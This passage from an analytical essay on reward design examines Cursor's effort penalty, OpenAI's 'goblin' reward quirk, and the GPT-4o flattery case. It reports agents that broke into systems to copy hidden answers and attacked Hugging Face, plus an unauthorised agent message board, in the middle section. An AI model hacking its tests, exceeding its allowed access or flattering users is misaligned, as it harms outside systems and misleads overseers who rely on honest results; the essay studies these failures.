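Cursor also uses a non-linear utility on purpose. For Composer 2, it subtracts a penalty for effort that rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Effort is a weighted sum of the tokens, tool requests and turns in the whole attempt, so the penalty applies to a total, as in ESR. With one choice of settings, the penalty for effort $x$ is $2(\sqrt{1+x}-1)$. If the model uses 8 units of effort on each of two tasks, the penalties add up to 8. They also add up to 8 if it uses 3 units on an easy task and 15 on a hard one, although that is two more units of effort in total. The curve therefore encourages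 the model to save its effort for hard tasks, as Cursor intended.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked the investigators to check for it. OpenAI later traced the increase to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of answers but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

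OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words, and in 76.2 per cent of the datasets the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher. This is more direct evidence than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, because it tests a specific reward on comparable answers. OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so OpenAI also added an instruction against mentioning creatures to its coding product.

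The fault was in one reward rather than in the balance between several. OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. Some of the model's answers had also gone back into its training data, which reinforced the habit. Behaviour that is rewarded only in certain situations may spread to others.

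### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the agents were trying to find the test's solutions instead of working them out, and that training had rewarded similar cheating. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a hidden software library broke into the place that held the original, copied the answer and received a positive reward. In the parts of the report on causes and remedies, OpenAI does not blame the way it combined rewards.

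OpenAI also blames tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board.

One of OpenAI's planned remedies is to extend reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour to more of its training and keep them active in every kind of task. This suggests that some tasks had no such reward or only a weak one, so the problem would be an omitted objective more than a bad trade-off. The report doesn't specify whether OpenAI will add these rewards to the one for finishing a task or use them as a veto.

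Outsiders have not checked this explanation of the training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research (2026) lists the earlier incidents from training as out of scope. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI's own report for quoting almost none of the agents' reasoning and none of its employees'.

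### A wrong weight or a wrong form?

OpenAI's account of GPT-4o makes the problem sound like a wrong weight. The same events could also have resulted from using a weighted sum when the user needed something else. Suppose each answer gets a primary score $x$ and a feedback score $y$, and the company must rank two pairs of answers.

| Answer | Primary score | Feedback score | Which the company wants |
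|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.4 | This one |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 1.0 | |
| Correct but cold | 0.95 | 0.3 | |
| Nearly as correct, and kinder | 0.85 | 0.4 | This one |

With the sum $x + wy$, the honest answer scores higher than the flattering one only if $w$ is below 0.5, and the kinder answer scores higher than the cold one only if $w$ is above 1, so no weight ranks both pairs correctly. A threshold gives the company its preferred answer in both pairs if feedback counts only for answers with a primary score of at least 0.8 and every answer that passes ranks above every answer that fails.

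A company that had seen only the first pair would conclude that its weight on feedback was too high. Lowering the weight would stop the flattery and seem to confirm the diagnosis, but it would also make the model colder than necessary without the company noticing. To tell the two faults apart, OpenAI would have to train versions that differ only in the weight on feedback and test each on both kinds of question. In its published account, OpenAI compares the April version only with the one before it, and those two also differed in memory and training data.
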